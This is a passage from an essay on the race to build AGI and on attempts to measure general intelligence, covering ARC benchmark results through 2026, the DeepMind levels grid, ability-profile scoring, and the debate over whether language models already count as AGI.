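Fisher and Severini also doubt that surveys of experts are independent evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's curves in *Superintelligence* (2014) and relied on polls of AI researchers. In the poll they examine, 31 per cent of those asked replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised. Researchers who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to answer. If singularitarian ideas had influenced them, Bostrom was partly measuring the spread of the forecasts he wanted to replace.

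Vinge had observed in 1993 that the advantage of getting there first would drive people to build superhuman machines. Fisher and Severini add, in their most important claim, that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be "in large part" because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Altman's email to Musk fits this claim closely. He thought that nobody could stop AI, so he proposed another company to build it, which gave Google a new competitor. Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly in 1999, when he wanted to finish AI before somebody else finished nanotechnology.

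Belief and competition can bring AGI sooner only if it is possible to build. Inventors believed in perpetual motion for centuries and raced one another to achieve it, but none succeeded. If competition does bring AGI sooner, the people who expected AGI were at least right that it could be built.

Fisher and Severini hope that more doubt would give governments and companies room to choose, but a little doubt might not be enough. Suppose joining the race costs a company £10 billion, and the company has an even chance of winning and expects first place to be worth £1,000 billion if AGI is possible. Joining pays on average if the company puts the probability that AGI is possible above 2 per cent. Weak transformationalists would therefore join as readily as strong ones, and so would some firm sceptics.

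Changing the rewards may therefore do more than changing the beliefs. Altman and Brockman argue for common rules partly because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind, and Constantin quotes their statement that September's pause came "at a real competitive cost". MIRI similarly wants a treaty because no company has much incentive to stop alone.

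## General-purpose models and the tests of generality, 2019 to 2026

The companies in this race mostly built large language models, which are hard to class as either narrow or general AI. Their training looks narrow. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes it as only supplying the missing last word of a text. But almost any kind of knowledge can help with that, and completing "so the murderer must have been …" may require knowing the plot of a whole novel.

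A user can also teach a language model something that nobody trained it to do. If she writes that the plural of "blick" is "blicken" and the plural of "dorp" is "dorpen", then asks for the plural of "tove", a good model will answer "toven". AlphaZero needed a new network for each game, but a language model can learn a new rule from two examples using the same network. The lesson does not change the network's weights, however, so the model loses it when the conversation ends unless other software saves it. Such a model is general if the test is how many tasks it can do, but not if learning must accumulate, as Voss wanted. Several groups of researchers tried to settle by measurement whether such models are general.

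### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argued that AI researchers were measuring skill when they should have been measuring how efficiently a system acquires it. He pointed out that developers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. Skill at chess is therefore better evidence of intelligence in a person, who had to learn the game, than in a machine.

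Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, given three things:

- **Priors:** what the system knows about a task before it starts.
- **Experience:** how much it learns from practice.
- **Generalisation difficulty:** how far the situations in the test differ from those in the practice.

He measured all three with the theory behind Kolmogorov complexity. Without its weights and averages, his formula divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience. Suppose two programs, both with priors of 0.1, reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6. One needs 0.2 of experience and scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. The other needs 0.5 and scores 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1, so it is half as intelligent on this task. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can calculate the exact quantities for a real system.

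Chollet thought a scale of intelligence had to refer to human tasks, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for every possible environment. He compared intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can swim the Channel or climb Everest, though human bodies evolved for neither, but she could not survive on Venus. Fitness is still worth measuring over the things people do. On this view, general intelligence is a matter of degree within a stated range of tasks, and "universal" intelligence is not a sensible goal.

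### One ARC puzzle

Chollet proposed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, as a test to go with the definition. Its puzzles rely only on knowledge that people seem to have from infancy, such as small numbers, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. They use no words or learned symbols such as arrows.

Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. This pair comes from a puzzle in the public training set. A # stands for a coloured square, and the gaps in the larger grid are only there to make it easier to read.

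```
Input        Output

# . #        # . #   . . .   # . #
. . .        . . .   . . .   . . .
. # .        . # .   . . .   . # .

. . .   . . .   . . .
             . . .   . . .   . . .
             . . .   . . .   . . .

             . . .   # . #   . . .
             . . .   . . .   . . .
             . . .   . # .   . . .
```

The solver then has to apply the same rule to a new input:

```
# . #
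# . #
# # .
```

One way to solve it is as follows:

1. The output is three times as wide and three times as high as the input, so it has room for nine copies.
2. The rule might be to enlarge the picture. But then each coloured square would become a solid block, and the output contains small patterns instead.
3. The rule might be to fill all nine places with copies. But six of them are empty.
4. The three copies are at the top left, top right and bottom middle, which is where the input has its coloured squares. So the rule is to replace each coloured square with a copy of the whole pattern.
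5. The new input has six coloured squares. The answer therefore has six copies, and the top middle, centre and bottom right stay empty.

An answer counts only if every square in the grid is right. A correct grid does not prove that the solver could use the rule elsewhere. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether systems that solve a puzzle can reuse its rule in closely related puzzles.

### From 3 per cent to 100

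AI systems solved nearly all of the original puzzles, partly by using a lot of computation. In March 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, introduced a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, scored 3 per cent on it. The best of 15,154 entries in that year's public contest scored 24 per cent at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize (2025) reported that December that the best commercial model had scored 37.6 per cent.

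ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what actions do, infer the likely goal and plan how to reach it. Every leading model scored below 1 per cent at launch. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved everything in one of two test setups.

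| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the later figures come from ARC Prize's own list of results. Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's figure of 70.3 per cent in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

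The human score of 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 is a group result. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the puzzle stayed in the set if at least two of them solved it, even if as many as eight failed. A single person could therefore score well below 100 per cent, and a model that scores 95.8 per cent may already outperform most individuals.

### What the two setups change

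The two setups use the same model weights but different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model. The harness determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests.

The standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, discards the model's reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes the model chose to write. The adapted setup uses two features of OpenAI's service. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material when the record gets too long.

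GPT-6 Astra scored far higher with the adapter than in the standard setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, which ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent in the standard setup. With the adapter, every score was at least 96.7 per cent, even with the extra reasoning switched off. On the games it solved in both setups, Astra used about half as much text with the adapter. Evidently, Astra could work out nearly all the games, but in the standard setup it mostly failed to retain what it had worked out.

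ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass with the standard setup, and that setup is clearly better for comparing different companies' models. The adapted score better measures whether a machine can learn these games, because the human players kept their memories from one move to the next. The adapter manages the model's memory and gives no hints about how any game works.

### What a perfect score leaves out

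About 500 members of the public played the games so that ARC Prize could count how many actions people needed. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This matters more than the score, because the number of actions is a rough measure of Chollet's "experience". ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI to need far more trial and error than people, even when it won.

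Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, which control moved which part and what to do next. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added others to fight guards and predict patrols. The human players had no such tools, so that trial measured Astra and its software together.

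Chollet's definition also includes priors, and the score doesn't control for them. In 2019 Chollet wrote that "AI systems with more extensive priors should not be benchmarked using such a test". A language model has trained on an enormous amount of text, including descriptions of thousands of games. Applied strictly, his rule disqualifies every system in the table above. An adult who has played video games since childhood also has an unfair advantage, though a much smaller one. Astra learns a new game from fewer actions than a person does, but nobody has shown that it is more efficient by Chollet's full definition, which also counts what it learned beforehand.

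Another doubt, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises, is that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The results for smaller models support this. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 per cent on the original ARC and 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games instead of grid puzzles. Some of that gap may come from the setup, but probably not all of it. If the grid puzzles measured a general ability to learn, the model should have done better on the games.

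ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not regard Astra as AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. When the foundation launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so no result could have settled whether a system was AGI. It did not raise its standard afterwards, although its judgement of Astra could look like the AI effect again.

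### A grid of performance and generality

ARC tests one kind of learning, but researchers at Google DeepMind, among them Legg, wanted a way to classify any AI system by what it can do. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) placed systems on a grid according to their performance and whether they were narrow or general. They judged systems by results, regardless of method. They did not require a system to have a body, but they expected a general system to be able to learn new skills.

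| Level | Performance | Narrow examples in 2023 | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Like an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
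| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None |

Level 0, below these, is for software that involves no AI, such as a calculator. Deep Blue was far better at chess than ChatGPT was at anything in 2023, but it is in the narrow column, and playing better chess would not have made it general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) still classed systems from about 2024 as Emerging AGI.

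To reach a level in the general column, a system has to meet that level's standard on "most" tasks, so its rating depends heavily on what "most" means. Suppose a chatbot's percentiles on ten tasks are 99, 99, 95, 92, 90, 80, 60, 40, 20 and 5. If "most" means six tasks out of ten, its sixth-best score is 80 and it is Competent. If "most" means eight, its eighth-best score is 40 and it is only Emerging. The rating also depends on which tasks are chosen, since tasks from a law office would produce a very different result from tasks in a nursery.

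The two columns are a further weakness, because a program that reads one kind of X-ray and a program that can do everything a hospital's radiologists do would both be narrow, despite the huge difference between them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the division for this reason and, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), proposed five degrees of generality based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. Google DeepMind itself has since gone further in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which lists mental abilities to test. It argues that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare machines properly with people.

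### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and made each worth ten points. Psychologists derived that theory from a century of human test results, and it underlies most modern intelligence tests.

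| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The profile is "jagged", with GPT-5 getting full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. The memory test has questions as easy as "What was the address I mentioned earlier today?" Developers compensate for this weakness by giving the model a very long text to work from, or by letting it search saved notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", and think they hide the weakness and will fail when a job requires weeks of accumulated experience.

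Adding up the points can also hide the weakness. A system with no long-term memory could still score 90, and Hendrycks and colleagues advise readers to look at the profile rather than the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) builds on their work with a measure that penalises imbalance. The simplest way to penalise it is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. With two abilities at 100 and 20 per cent, the ordinary average is 60, but the square root of their product is about 45. If any ability is at zero, the product is zero, so GPT-5 would score 0 instead of 57. Which score is more accurate depends on whether the other abilities can make up for a missing memory.

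General intelligence also doesn't require a perfect score. The list works as a description of a typical healthy adult, but many obviously intelligent people would score below 100. A deaf professor, for example, would lose all ten points for hearing and speech, and more for remembering sounds. GPT-5 lost points on speed partly because it reacted slowly and handled a mouse pointer clumsily.

The scores for reasoning are probably out of date. All three points that GPT-5 lost for reasoning were for finding hidden rules, including in a card-sorting test where the player learns only whether each guess was right. The best models have since solved nearly all of ARC's puzzles, which Hendrycks and colleagues count under the same ability. In October 2025 they thought that a score of 100 was unlikely within a year and that memory storage was perhaps the largest obstacle.

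### The case that AGI is already here

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that language models already had general intelligence. According to Johnson's account for their university, they first ruled out requiring perfection or the ability to do every kind of mental work, since no person meets those requirements. They also said a mind need not resemble a human one or surpass the best humans. They counted a system as generally intelligent if it performs well, and not just superficially, in many areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning.

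They then looked for evidence of increasing strength, as we do with people:

1. At the first level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. Language models had by then passed a Turing test.
2. At the next, it wins gold medals at academic olympiads and solves problems of doctoral standard in several fields.
3. At the highest, it makes revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever do.

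Chen and colleagues thought the best models had reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would be asking too much. They answered the objection that models invent facts by pointing out that people confidently misremember things. They argued that a system could be intelligent without a body, citing Stephen Hawking, who did his physics while almost unable to move. They accepted that a system that acts only when asked may lack autonomy, but considered autonomy separate from intelligence.

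Business leaders said much the same that September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, as saying that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "I do think we're there". Neither said what definition or test he was using. Their companies also sell AI or the chips for it, so their opinions are weaker evidence than the academics' argument.

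### The case that it is not

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accused Chen and colleagues of changing the definition of AGI. They wrote that the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that good results on tests, which companies can train for, do not establish it. They were right about Legg and Hutter's definition and Voss's, but the original definitions were less uniform than they implied. For instance, they treated economic definitions as a later weakening of the term, although Gubrud's, the earliest known, was already about replacing people at work.

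They also argued that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they have never seen, without having anything like our idea of a person. In one of their examples, people and language models often reached the same verdict on how reliable various news sources were. When the evidence was thin, however, people tended to withhold judgement, whereas the models gave confident answers even after being told that the evidence was uncertain. This is a good objection because a better test could detect that difference in behaviour.

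In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) went further, arguing that the known mechanism that generates a model's text is enough to explain its behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence. McDermott's defence of Deep Blue's "blind" search applies here too. If neuroscientists ever fully explain the brain's mechanism, Vannacci's rule would leave no need to infer intelligence in humans either. Knowing that a model predicts words also explains rather little, since, as Bergen pointed out, nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

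As further evidence, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cited an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a finding that few firms were making real money from it. But firms can be slow to use a capable machine for the same reasons that they are slow to use anything new. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than AI's own abilities do. If so, low productivity in 2026 is weak evidence of how intelligent AI is.

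The lack of lasting learning is harder to dismiss. A new bookkeeper has to ask only once where the invoices are, and within months can tell which suppliers always overcharge. A language model with good notes can look up where the invoices are, but its weights don't change as it works. Chen and colleagues could reply that people can also be intelligent without being able to form new memories. Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form most new memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he could not live independently. His case equally supports the claim that a system without memory can be intelligent and the critics' claim that such a system could not do what most adults do. By Voss's definition, the lack of lasting learning is still a serious failing in language models.

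Their abilities are also uneven in ways that would be strange in a person. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of an ordinary computer. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because each depends on how hard the test's questions are. Still, few mathematicians who could solve the FrontierMath problems would have much trouble using a spreadsheet. The differences between leading models are smaller. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on an index of mathematical ability, but 164 on the software index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

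Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had tried to prevent such arguments by agreeing on a test beforehand. They listed ten very different tasks and said it would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI if a single system completed at least eight. Marcus referred to the list when he answered Huang.

### What the proofs of 2026 are evidence for

When Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote their reply, AI's best results in mathematics were solutions to some of the many problems left by Paul Erdős. They objected that some of those problems had stayed open only because hardly anyone had worked on them, and that the solutions mostly recombined known techniques. The first objection does not apply to what came later in the year:

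- In September, OpenAI disclosed a proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. An internal model found the proof and GPT-6 Astra put it into a form that a computer could check.
- In November, OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is a fast method for finding the best plan under many constraints, whose number of steps does not depend on how many digits the figures have.
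- In December, an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, about operations on infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, a mathematics blog, describes the proof as five pages long.
- Two days later, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), it found spaces that match an ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

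The Riemann hypothesis was also solved in November, with AI's help. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that turned the Solar System into a computer to solve it.

These results are strong evidence against the view that language models only repeat what they have read. Nobody had written the proofs down, so no model could have memorised them, and many able people had tried to find them. The proofs may still recombine known techniques, but so does much human mathematics. The problems also come from very different branches of mathematics, and a specialist in one would usually need years to contribute to another.

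Mathematical achievements are much weaker evidence of general intelligence. Chollet argued that no single skill demonstrates intelligence unless the skill is learning itself, and Hofstadter's mistake about chess shows the risk of inferring general intelligence from one ability. We consider great human mathematicians generally intelligent because they can also hold a conversation, learn to drive and remember last week. *Levels of AGI* would classify a machine that proved every theorem and did nothing else as superhuman but narrow. The comparison with chess is limited because Deep Blue could do nothing else, while today's leading models can do many other things, but that breadth has to be established separately.

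The abilities also have to belong to the same system. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal for researchers in the field, pointed out that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was more capable than GPT-6 Astra and was not the one Brockman and Huang were praising. A company with one model that proves theorems and another that excels at unfamiliar games would still have to show that either model can do both.

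AI may also have got so far in mathematics because a program can check whether a proof is right. During training, developers can let a model attempt a problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that succeed, much as AlphaZero learned from games with a definite winner. There is no such check for deciding which problems deserve attention. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want.

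Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They gave leading AI agents an open-ended task, to do AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the trial with newer models because they expect AI to keep improving quickly. The rejections do not place the agents below ordinary human intelligence, since most adults could not write a publishable research paper either, though a person who could settle the Navier–Stokes problem would be expected to.
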